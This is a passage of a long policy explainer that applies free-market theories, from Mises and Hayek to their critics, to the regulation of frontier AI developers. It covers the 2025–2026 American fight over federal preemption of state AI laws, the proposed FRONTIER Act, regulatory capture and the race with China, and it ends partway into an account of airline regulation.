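# Free Markets and Government Regulation of Frontier AI Development

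## What a free market is and which rules it can contain

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. They sell access to their models at prices they set, and they compete for customers, engineers and chips. Regulation means binding rules that the state sets for private firms. It differs from state ownership, where the government owns the firm, and from state direction, where officials decide what a private firm makes.

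In debates over regulating frontier AI companies, one side often objects that a proposed law would end the free market in AI, and the other replies that every market has laws. They frequently talk past each other because "free market" has several meanings. Nearly everyone would accept a rough definition of it as a market in which buyers and sellers decide prices, quantities and entry, but people disagree about how much law such a market allows.

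Whether a law leaves a market free is a separate question from whether the law is a good idea. A rule can leave a market completely free and still waste money, while laws against selling nerve gas shut down a market for excellent reasons.

### Four meanings of "free market"

The strictest meaning of "free market" is laissez-faire, the view that the state should only protect persons and property and enforce contracts. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises was its best-known defender in the twentieth century. The American economist Walter Block bases it on the libertarian "non-aggression axiom", which forbids anyone to initiate force against other people or their property. In *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* (1996), he applies this to working hours, arguing that if two adults agree on a week of 100 hours, or even 150, nobody else has the right to stop them. The same reasoning rules out most safety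 regulation, because such regulation forbids deals that both parties want. Laissez-faire still includes law, courts and police, and a factory that ruins its neighbour's crops must pay for the damage.

Friedrich Hayek, Mises's pupil, allowed the state a considerably larger role. His free market has free prices, open entry, and general rules, which the state announces in advance and applies equally to everyone in the same position. A general rule may forbid a dangerous way of making something. Hayek feared discretionary orders, which are decisions by officials about a particular firm or product that no published rule dictates.

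Other writers put competition at the centre and expect the state to secure it. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith attacked monopolies and exclusive privileges, many of which merchants had obtained by lobbying Parliament. He warned that dealers always gain from narrowing the competition, so legislators should treat any law they propose with great suspicion. Economists now use the term "regulatory capture" for the bending of regulation to serve the firms under it. Smith did not object to safety rules in principle. He favoured a ban on very small banknotes and compared it to the law that made builders put up party walls to stop fires from spreading. He conceded that both rules infringed natural liberty, but thought them justified because a few people's use of that liberty endangered everyone else.

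The ordoliberals were a school of German economists and lawyers that formed around Walter Eucken in Freiburg in the 1930s. They had seen companies use freedom of contract to destroy competition. In 1897 Germany's highest court ruled that cartel agreements were binding contracts, and over the following decades cartels spread through German industry. Eucken concluded that a competitive market needs a legal order that secures open entry, private property, stable money and predictable policy, and that makes whoever takes the profit from an activity liable for its losses. On this view, a single AI company that could keep every rival out would make the market unfree even if the government did nothing.

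A fourth group of writers denies that any market is free of state rules. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, argued in 1923 that property is a form of state coercion. The law stops a hungry person from taking someone else's food, so the hungry person must work for someone who can pay, and the wage they agree on depends on what the law lets each of them withhold. Karl Polanyi, in *The Great Transformation* (1944), described how the British state created national markets in land and labour through deliberate legislation. Ha-Joon Chang, in *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism* (2010), recalls a British bill of 1819 to bar children under nine from cotton mills and limit older children to twelve hours of work a day. Opponents called it an attack on freedom of contract. Hardly anyone today thinks a ban on child labour makes a labour market unfree, and Chang concludes that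 a market looks free only to people who already accept its rules.

All markets have rules, so a rule does not make a market unfree just by being a rule. But it doesn't follow that every rule leaves a market free. A law that enforces contracts for bread and a law that fixes the price of bread are both state rules, but the first lets bakers and their customers choose the price, while the second gives that choice to an official.

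Chang could answer that deciding which differences matter is also a political choice, and to some extent it is. The law has to settle who owns what before anybody can trade, and there is no neutral way to settle it. But once the law has settled ownership, whether the traders or the government set the price is a question of fact, and so is whether a newcomer may start a business. These facts come in degrees, so one market can be freer than another even though all markets depend on law.

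### Hayek's test

Hayek's view is the most useful of the four for judging particular laws, because he said which kinds of rule a free market can contain and why. He set out this test in a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) where he otherwise attacks central planning, and he carefully distinguished that attack from what he called "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude".

He began with what the state must leave alone. People must be free to buy and sell at any price that someone else will accept. Entry into each trade must be open to all on equal terms, and the law should not tolerate private groups' attempts to close it by force. The state must not control the price or quantity of particular goods, because prices then stop reflecting changes in circumstances that no official could track, and people can no longer use them to decide what to produce.

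Hayek held that limits on how firms may produce things need not harm competition, provided they "affect all potential producers equally" and the state does not use them to control prices and quantities indirectly. His examples were bans on certain poisons, special precautions in using them, limits on working hours, and sanitary requirements. All of these raise costs, but he thought they could be well worth it, and that the only question about any of them was whether the advantages exceeded the social costs.

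The condition about indirect control matters because a safety rule can also limit supply. Suppose a city requires every taxi to pass a brake inspection. Any driver whose taxi has sound brakes can still work. But if the city employs only one inspector, who has time for 200 cars a year, the requirement also limits the number of taxis.

In 1960 Hayek returned to the subject and shifted the emphasis of his test from competition to the rule of law. Under this test, a government may pursue almost any aim through general rules, but it may not pursue even a good one by giving specific orders to particular people. Price controls fail this test for more than economic reasons. If the official price is lower than the market price, more people want the good than can have it. No general rule can settle who gets it, so officials must decide case by case.

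Licensing, a requirement to obtain official permission before doing something, is compatible with a free market only under some conditions. Hayek accepted that the state might let only qualified people sell poisons or firearms, provided that everyone who met the published conditions had a right to the licence and could enforce it in an independent court. A licence that depends on an official's opinion of "local need" does not meet this standard. Hayek was lukewarm even about licences he thought permissible, and suggested that letting only qualified people call themselves doctors might work better than forbidding everyone else to practise medicine.

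Hayek left room for officials to act quickly, since someone has to be able to order the slaughter of diseased cattle or the demolition of a house in the path of a fire. He asked that the law define such cases in advance and that a court be able to review whether the measure was necessary. He also thought the state should pay full compensation when it overrides somebody's rights for the public good, partly as a matter of justice and partly because a government that has to pay will think harder about whether the public gain is worth the loss.

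A drafter can use general words to single out one target. Germany's tariff of 1902 gave special treatment to brown or dappled mountain cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level, with at least a month's summer grazing above 800 metres, a description that targeted Swiss cattle without naming Switzerland. An AI law that applies above a certain amount of computing power raises the same suspicion, because it may cover only five or six well-known firms. Such a threshold can still be a genuine general rule if the danger does grow with computing power and any other firm that crosses the threshold comes under the same duties.

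One of Hayek's own examples fits his test poorly. He thought a ban on phosphorus matches, which poisoned the workers who made them, should be judged by comparing its costs and gains. But a ban sets the quantity of the product at zero. The likeliest defence is that buyers wanted fire and could still get it from other matches at a market price, so the ban was in effect a rule about how to make matches. This defence is weaker when a banned product has fewer substitutes.

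Economists draw a related distinction between two kinds of regulation. Economic regulation, such as rent control, sets prices or quantities, or decides which firms may enter a market. Safety regulation covers how firms make, test or sell a product, and aims to prevent harm. Hayek's test permits a great deal of safety regulation but very little economic regulation. The labels are only a first guide, however, because a safety rule can have the same effect as an economic one, as in the example of the overworked taxi inspector.

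Hayek did not think a rule was wise just because it passed the test. He expected most rules about production methods to be unwise. He argued that their drawbacks are easy to underestimate, and that nobody can count the inventions they prevent by forbidding experiments.

### The stricter replies

Block thinks all this concedes far too much. He calls Hayek "lukewarm, at best" in his support for laissez-faire, and complains that *The Road to Serfdom* lacks a guiding principle. On working hours, he adds an economic argument to the moral one. Hours fell, he says, because better technology and skills made workers more productive and they took part of the gain as leisure. The laws merely formalized a change that was already happening. If a government had imposed a 40-hour week on a society so poor that people had to work 80 hours to eat, many would have starved.

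The historical claim may well be largely right, but it doesn't refute Hayek's test. If hours laws did nothing, they were pointless, and if they came too early, they were cruel. Those are objections to the wisdom of the laws, and they don't show that employers stopped competing or that wages stopped moving. Block's moral argument is the real disagreement, and someone who accepts the non-aggression axiom has no reason to apply Hayek's test at all.

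Block and Hayek also disagree about monopoly. Hayek thought that a man who owned the only spring in an oasis, after the others had dried up, could coerce the people who had settled there. Block sides with the economist Murray Rothbard, who replied that the owner did not poison the other springs, supplies something vital, and may charge what he likes. Readers who agree with Rothbard will see no threat to market freedom in an AI company that became dominant without breaking the law, but those who agree with Smith or Eucken will see one.

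Mises objected that no stable system exists between the market and full state control, because one intervention leads to another. He made this argument in the 1920s and presented it in a popular form in a 1950 lecture, using milk as the example. A government caps the price of milk so that poor families can afford it. The dairy farmers with the highest costs now lose money on milk and switch to butter or meat, so less milk reaches the shops than before, which is the opposite of what the government wanted. The government can repeal the cap, or it can cap the price of cattle feed so that those farmers break even. If it caps feed, the feed producers with the highest costs drop out, and the government must then cap the prices of what they buy. Step by step, it ends up fixing prices and wages everywhere and ordering people to produce.

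This is too strong as a prediction, because governments often stop halfway or turn back. The United States imposed general wage and price controls in 1971 and had dropped most of them by 1974. But the argument explains very well why price controls lead to more controls, and Hayek agreed with much of it. He too rejected a "middle way" between competition and central direction, and said that planning and competition can be combined only when the planning is *for* competition.

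It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond price controls. The milk example works because the law holds down the price while the farmer's costs stay the same. A law that requires dairies to pasteurise milk raises their costs but does not cap the price. Dairies can charge somewhat more to cover those costs, so no shortage forces the government to intervene further. Mises treated restrictions on production separately from interference with prices.

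Safety rules can still multiply in another way. If a law covers AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers have a reason to train just below the threshold. Regulators then have a reason to lower it or to write a second definition of which models are covered. This process is milder than the one Mises described, and regulators can decide whether each step is worth taking.

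### Harm to outsiders and ignorance among buyers

Even economists who like markets usually accept that unregulated trade can go wrong in two ways that bear on product safety.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't reflect it. The standard example is factory smoke, which harms the neighbours. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for that harm, so the factory produces more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay. Hayek included smoke, noise and deforestation among the problems that prices cannot regulate, where "direct regulation by authority" may have to replace them. AI can also produce externalities, as when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) damages the computers of someone who never bought it.

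One of Block's two replies is that the idea would justify too much. Window boxes, soap and smiling at strangers all benefit people who do not pay for them, and if every such benefit justified a subsidy, the state could intervene in anything. This is a fair objection to the view that an externality is enough to justify intervention. It is weaker against Hayek, who would also ask whether the intervention was worth its cost, which would rule out a government department to promote smiling.

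The other reply is better. The law stops people from dumping garbage on a neighbor's lawn, but for many years it did not stop them from burning the garbage and letting the soot land there. Block says government failed to enforce property rights, which implies that the remedy for smoke is a lawsuit. He quotes Mises, who attributed external costs to "loopholes" in the system of private ownership.

Where lawsuits work, they are an attractive answer because they need no regulator and leave the factory free to find the cheapest way to cut its smoke. But a lawsuit needs a victim who can identify the culprit, evidence that the culprit caused the harm, and a defendant who can afford to pay. These conditions may hold when soot comes from one chimney, but not when it comes from a thousand. They also fail when an accident is so large that the damages exceed everything the company owns. A company facing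 that risk has no financial reason to guard against the part of the loss it could never pay.

Information asymmetry means that the seller knows much more about a product's quality or danger than the buyer. The economist George Akerlof worked out the consequences in 1970, using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls and buyers offer still less. In the extreme case the trade collapses, even though many buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car if they could have recognised one.

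Hayek regarded preventing fraud and deception, including the "exploitation of ignorance", as an essential task of the law. Block objects to that phrase. If a seller puts rocks in your five-pound bag of potatoes, he has robbed you. If he charges you $1,000 for real potatoes because you have no idea what potatoes cost, he has taken advantage of your ignorance but stolen nothing. Block argues that markets work by rewarding people who know more than others, and that high profits then attract more sellers and the ignorance goes away.

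This argument is persuasive about prices, which a buyer can check at the next stall, but hidden dangers are harder to check. When a developer tests a new model before release, its customers know only what it tells them about the results. If it conceals a serious defect, the case is closer to the rocks than to the expensive potatoes. A disclosure rule, which requires a company to publish or report information but not to get permission to sell, addresses this problem without restricting prices or market entry.

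### How economic freedom indices treat regulation

Two think tanks that favour free markets, the Fraser Institute in Canada and the Heritage Foundation in the United States, rank countries each year by economic freedom. Their scoring shows what free-market advocates count as a loss of freedom in practice.

The Fraser Institute's *Economic Freedom of the World 2025* scores regulation under four headings. Credit regulation includes state ownership of banks and controls on interest rates. Labour regulation includes minimum wages, hiring and firing, wage bargaining, working hours and conscription. Business regulation combines a survey question about the burden of government rules, a consultancy's rating of how far regulation raises the cost of doing business, a measure of whether officials act impartially, and the time firms spend on their taxes. Freedom to compete includes the days and fees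 it takes to start a company. Nothing under credit, labour or business regulation scores product safety law as such. A safety rule can lower a country's score only indirectly, for instance by raising business costs enough to affect the survey answers or the consultancy's rating.

The Fraser Institute's index of economic freedom takes points off countries that limit overtime or the length of the working day. Hayek accepted such limits, calling them "fully compatible with the preservation of competition".

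The Heritage Foundation's *The 12 Economic Freedoms* (2026) also lists limits on hours and workplace conditions among the interventions that hold labour markets back, and it describes the licensing of new businesses as an especially common obstacle to entrepreneurs. Its view of how rules should be applied is close to Hayek's. It argues that two countries with identical regulations can impose different burdens, because even and transparent enforcement lets firms plan ahead, while inconsistent enforcement makes business unpredictable. In finance, the Heritage Foundation favours disclosure requirements and independent auditing but objects to regulation that goes beyond securing transparency and honesty.

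Switzerland has plenty of safety law and other regulation, yet two institutions with every reason to be hard on regulation rank it near the top of the world for economic freedom. It came second in Fraser's 2026 ranking, according to *Global economic freedom edges up, but pandemic damage lingers* (Randall, 2026), and second in the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026), with 83.7 points out of 100. Swiss law includes a general product safety statute, requires official authorisation before a company may sell a new medicine, and caps the normal working week in industry at 45 hours.

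A country can rank high overall despite a poor mark for regulation if it has good marks for sound money or low taxes. But Hong Kong came first overall and second for regulation in Fraser's 2026 ranking, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong retains position as world's freest economy* (2026). It too requires drug companies to register medicines before selling them.

The rankings are weak evidence about any single law, and the two institutes disagree even about whole countries. In 2026, Fraser ranked the United States fifth and Heritage ranked it 22nd. Heritage raised its American score by 2.6 points and credited the Trump administration's tax and regulatory reforms. Fraser's 2026 edition uses data from 2024, and the institute projects that the American score will fall once it adds the figures for 2025, a decline that Randall attributes to tariffs. The indices show only that a country can have extensive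 safety law and still have a market that committed free-market advocates call free.

### Four questions for any rule

Hayek's test and the objections to it yield four questions to put to any rule for AI developers:

- Does the rule set prices or quantities?
- Does it close entry?
- Is it general and known in advance?
- Do its benefits exceed its costs?

The questions about prices, entry and generality help determine whether a rule leaves the market free, while the question about benefits and costs helps determine whether the rule is wise. A law that caps what a developer may charge for access to its model restricts market freedom by controlling prices, and a quota on the number of models a company may release does so by controlling quantities. A testing requirement controls neither, unless there are so few official testers that delays limit how many models can be released.

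Regulation rarely bars new firms from a market outright. More often, it makes entry harder by imposing a fixed cost. A compliance bill of a few million dollars means little to a company that spends billions on computing, but it could bankrupt a start-up. A rule that exempts small developers, or scales its duties to the danger of the model, avoids most of this problem. With licences, the main question is whether applicants who meet the published conditions are entitled to one.

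A law is not general when it lets officials decide about one company or one model without a published rule to follow. A general law does not have to foresee everything, so officials can have some discretion in applying a standard if the standard is public and a court can review their decisions.

The benefits and harms of a rule are hardest to judge for frontier AI, because both include things that nobody has seen. A rule may prevent Hayek's uncounted inventions, and it may also prevent accidents that have not happened yet and might not happen even without it. People who agree about whether a law leaves the market free can therefore disagree about whether to pass it. Someone may also support a law while admitting that it makes the market less free. Hayek would have objected, since he thought that a government should reject measures incompatible with a free system even when they were the only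 effective means to a desirable end. But a person who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may well think the loss of freedom justified.

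## The free-market case against AI rules and the fight over American state laws

Since 2025, American opponents of AI regulation have focused much of their effort on whether states, or only the federal government, may regulate AI. Congress has passed no general law for frontier developers, so states have written their own. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and other states have passed laws on matters such as deepfakes and automated hiring. Much of the technology industry, the Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress want federal law to override state law, which is called preemption.

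### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be hard to comply with "50 different sets of regulation". The House then passed a ten-year ban on such laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Senators softened the ban by instead limiting certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that held back from regulating AI. Cruz then offered a five-year version that exempted some child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent. His negotiating partner, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, backed out, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

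The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz thought the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and that he voted for removal himself after the compromise failed.

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also promised not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) notes that House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill in November. Congress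 again did not pass it.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that fifty state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states force ideological bias into models or regulate beyond their own borders. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

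A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the Commerce Department missed its deadline. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat still influenced Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. Legislators from both parties in other states kept introducing them.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let states regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, head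 of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complaining that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling".

In July the two sponsors introduced the draft's provisions on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a federal system of published safety frameworks, annual audits and incident reports. In exchange, states could not impose new duties related to catastrophic risk on AI developers in those areas. Saxena (2026) found that the full House had taken up none of that summer's AI bills by mid-September (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*).

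At the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the proposed terms are already shifting toward their position. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

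### Dispersed knowledge

The free-market case against AI rules draws on five arguments that economists developed long before anyone applied them to AI. The best known comes from Hayek's article *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The facts an economy depends on, such as what people want and which machines are idle, are scattered among millions of people, and many of these facts never reach a statistician. Prices let people act on facts they don't know. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

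Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this to AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery in which rival firms try out products and business models and find out which ones work. He opposes state ownership because officials who owned part of an AI company would have to guess which firms and technical approaches deserved support. Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a more sensible way to deal with worries about AI, which puts him close to Hayek's test.

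The same ignorance can weaken safety rules. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a proxy for danger used because nobody can measure danger directly. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Trahan's office says officials could raise the threshold but doesn't mention a power to lower it. Under the bill, government-licensed verifiers would also assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. Hayek would have doubted that anyone could add up those benefits, since many depend on uses that customers haven't invented yet.

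The knowledge argument rests on the assumptions that the important information is scattered, that competition will bring it out, and that people who choose badly bear most of the loss themselves. These assumptions describe the market for writing assistants fairly well, but not the market for models that could help somebody build a biological weapon, where the developer alone holds the test results and most victims of an attack would never have bought anything. A disclosure rule would give buyers and rivals more information without replacing the market's judgement with an official's.

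The economist Daron Acemoglu uses Hayek to argue for regulation. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, he rejects the idea that AI could make central planning work. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take the grain, and that this, rather than a miscalculation, caused the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu then asks whether a market led by a few AI companies is still decentralised in Hayek's sense. If a large share of humanity gets its information from the same model, private firms have produced some of the concentration that Hayek feared from the state. Preserving decentralisation may therefore require regulation.

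He admits that Google's control of information differs from the Chinese Communist Party's. The difference is large because customers can leave Google. The market has also become less concentrated than he expected. He wrote of a duopoly of Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic has since become a leading developer. His argument supports rules that keep the market open to new companies, such as competition law, more than it supports safety rules, which can increase concentration if they are too expensive to follow.

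### Incumbents and newcomers

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the standard account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry gains a great deal from a favourable rule, while each voter loses too little to bother learning about it, so the industry lobbies and voters don't resist. One of the most valuable favours is the power to keep out new rivals. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter where trucks threatened the railways more, as one would expect if the railways had influenced legislators.

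In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. This gave critics of AI regulation an obvious example of a large company proposing a rule that could hurt its smaller rivals. OpenAI could easily have afforded to apply for a license. If the requirement had kept smaller rivals out, the public would have faced higher prices and fewer choices.

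By 2025, however, the big companies were lobbying for less regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Stigler's theory explains this just as well, since companies seek whichever laws benefit them, sometimes including laws against regulation. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, told Congress that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

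The danger of capture is a good reason to distrust the industry's proposals, whether for more regulation or less, and to prefer rules that give officials little power for companies to exploit. Officials who can refuse licences can keep a rival out of the market, which they could not do if they only received safety plans. The FRONTIER Act falls between these two approaches, because the largest developers would have to hire verifiers, who would have an interest in keeping their clients happy. The sponsors evidently saw the problem, since the bill would have government auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

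Even an honest regulator can accidentally favour incumbents, because compliance has fixed costs. Suppose that an annual audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $3 million. That is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 30 per cent for one with revenue of $10 million. The gap widens if several states each require a different audit. The harm falls on founders who give up and on customers who never see the products those founders would have built. The argument assumes that small firms owe the same duties as large ones and that competition depends on newcomers.

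The FRONTIER Act addresses this objection by limiting its audit to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The smallest company it covers would pay $9 million over that period for the hypothetical $3 million annual audit, less than 1 per cent of its AI spending. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would have to use verifiers.

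The start-up argument also fits the FRONTIER Act badly. The bill would protect AI developers from new state duties on catastrophic risk but leave alone the state laws on companies that use or deploy AI. A start-up that sells a hiring tool built on another company's model would still have to comply with the laws of every state where it has customers, while OpenAI and Google would get a single set of national rules on catastrophic risk.

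### Investment under uncertainty

In a 1997 paper, the economic historian Robert Higgs blamed persistently low private investment in the United States in the late 1930s on "regime uncertainty", investors' fear that the Roosevelt administration would control, heavily tax or even take whatever they built. His evidence included polls of business executives and the extra interest that lenders demanded on long-term corporate bonds. Many economists give more weight to weak demand and to the tightening of monetary and fiscal policy around 1937, but it is plausible that a government can deter investment with threats it never carries out.

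State legislatures create plenty of uncertainty. After the moratorium's defeat, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending. A company planning a data centre that will take ten years to pay for itself cannot know which of the pending bills will pass. If it builds less as a result, everyone who would have used the extra capacity loses out.

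Investors do follow AI politics. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), which connects the fall with the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress. But a few days of share prices are weak evidence of how much companies will build. In his December 2025 order, Trump credited his policies with "trillions of dollars of investments", which companies committed while states were passing AI laws.

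Higgs was also writing about threats to property itself, which proposals for state ownership resemble much more closely than a duty to publish a safety plan does. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and Thierer cites reports that senior Trump officials discussed acquiring shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Federal officials' informal control over model releases in 2026 was also hard to predict. A statute with published duties leaves investors with less uncertainty than either state ownership proposals or informal control. Rep. Jay Obernolte makes this point for his own bill in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, where he promises developers "clear rules of the road".

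### The race with China

Trump's order describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The argument is that if a rule slows American developers by some months and Chinese developers ignore it, the United States loses its lead and is no safer, because equally dangerous models appear anyway. This assumes that rules cause real delay, that a lead of a few months matters, and that coming second would harm Americans more than an accident with a badly tested model.

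Closed AI models have a short lead over models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models at the start of December. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. Both comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

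If American developers lead Chinese ones by three months, a licensing system that delayed every American model by six months would put Chinese developers ahead. This is a serious objection to slow official approval. Requirements to publish a safety plan or undergo an annual audit are different, because a company can meet them while it trains the model.

China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules are mainly meant to keep chatbots within the government's limits on speech. If developers working under them can come within three months of the American leaders, much lighter American rules are unlikely to decide the race. Some rules would even protect the American lead. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain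 how they secure their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A rival that stole those files could catch up almost immediately.

### The conservative case for AI rules

Many of the people who stopped the moratorium were conservatives. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, led a letter against it that a majority of Republican governors signed. After the vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, wrote that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).

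Their case is partly about federalism and partly about property. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed for years to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted, and she saw no sense in stopping the only governments that were doing anything. Tennessee's ELVIS Act treats a singer's voice as the singer's property, so a company that clones it without permission is taking that property. Some libertarians reject intellectual property altogether, but anyone who accepts copyright can defend such a law without giving up much of laissez-faire.

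Laissez-faire is harder to defend when the users are children. Freedom of contract is meant for adults who can judge what they are buying. A 14-year-old talking to a chatbot is less able to do that, and even strict defenders of the market usually let parents or the law step in. Trump's order makes a similar exception by excluding state child-safety laws from its proposed preemption.

Blackburn did not object to preemption itself. In January 2026 she was promoting the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose full title includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry". According to the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), the bill would replace some state laws with a comprehensive federal framework.

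### One national market or fifty competing ones

Preemption is a federal intervention in the economy, even when its supporters present it as deregulation. The federal government overrules fifty elected state legislatures so that companies can sell across the country on the same terms. Free-market thinkers have good reasons both to support and to oppose this.

The case for uniform rules goes back to the US Constitution, which gave Congress power over commerce among the states partly to stop them from obstructing one another's trade. This reasoning applies well to AI because a developer usually offers the same model in all fifty states. The White House framework of March 2026 calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the phrase as central to the administration's theory. Developers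 also spend less complying with a single set of rules than with a different set in each state.

Hayek made the case for competition between governments in a 1939 essay on federations. Where people and capital can move freely, he argued, a state that burdens its industries too heavily will lose them, and this keeps state governments in check. States can also try different laws and copy the ones that work. Colorado passed a demanding AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices to consumers. Other states could watch and avoid the same trouble, whereas a federal mistake would have bound them all. It is hard to tell how much of Colorado's change came from learning, since the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks the new version loses important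 safety and testing requirements.

Hayek's mechanism works best when a company can escape a rule by leaving. A steelworks can escape California's rules on steelworks by moving to another state, but an AI developer that moves to Texas must still obey any Californian rule that applies to models sold to Californians. Few developers would give up a market of nearly 40 million people, so a large state with strict rules can end up setting the standard for the whole country. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's car emission standards. It makes uniform federal rules more attractive for AI than for most industries, and it partly supports Trump's complaint about states that regulate beyond their borders.

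The 2025 moratorium would have created uniformity by preventing every state from acting, without adding federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would create it by setting national rules for catastrophic risk. Trahan's floor preemption would give up much of that uniformity, because developers would face the federal minimum everywhere plus any stricter laws that individual states kept or added. No state could compete for AI companies by offering lighter rules than the federal ones. Supporters of strict rules may see this as an advantage, since states could still respond to new dangers while Congress debated. But somebody would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", and that will be difficult when, for example, a state requires tougher audits than the federal law but gives companies more time to report an accident.

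## Airlines: free prices with strict safety rules

From 1938 to 1978, the US government controlled airline fares and routes through the Civil Aeronautics Board. The government also decided whether aircraft and pilots were fit to fly, a job now done by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1978 Congress freed fares and routes but kept the safety rules, which makes airlines an unusually good test of whether a government can stop controlling an industry's prices and still regulate its safety.

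### How the board ran the market

Congress set up the system during the Depression, when politicians and airline executives wanted to end what they called destructive competition. The sixteen existing national airlines kept their routes, and the board never admitted another, although traffic grew by around 15 per cent a year. An airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. As a result, in 1958 a single airline had at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines shared that much on another 57, according to Borenstein and Rose's *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (2014).

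The board could set minimum, maximum or exact fares. It usually approved the general increases that airlines asked for and rejected discounts because they would hurt competitors. Even an airline with older, slower planes could not charge less.

High fares did not make the airlines unusually profitable. Because they could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, buying new aircraft and serving better food, until their costs rose to match their fares. When the board raised fares to help them, they added more flights. By the early 1970s more than half the seats were empty. The board also tried to limit competition on comfort, for instance by restricting sleeper seats. This resembles Mises's account of one control leading to another, though his example was a price that officials held too low.

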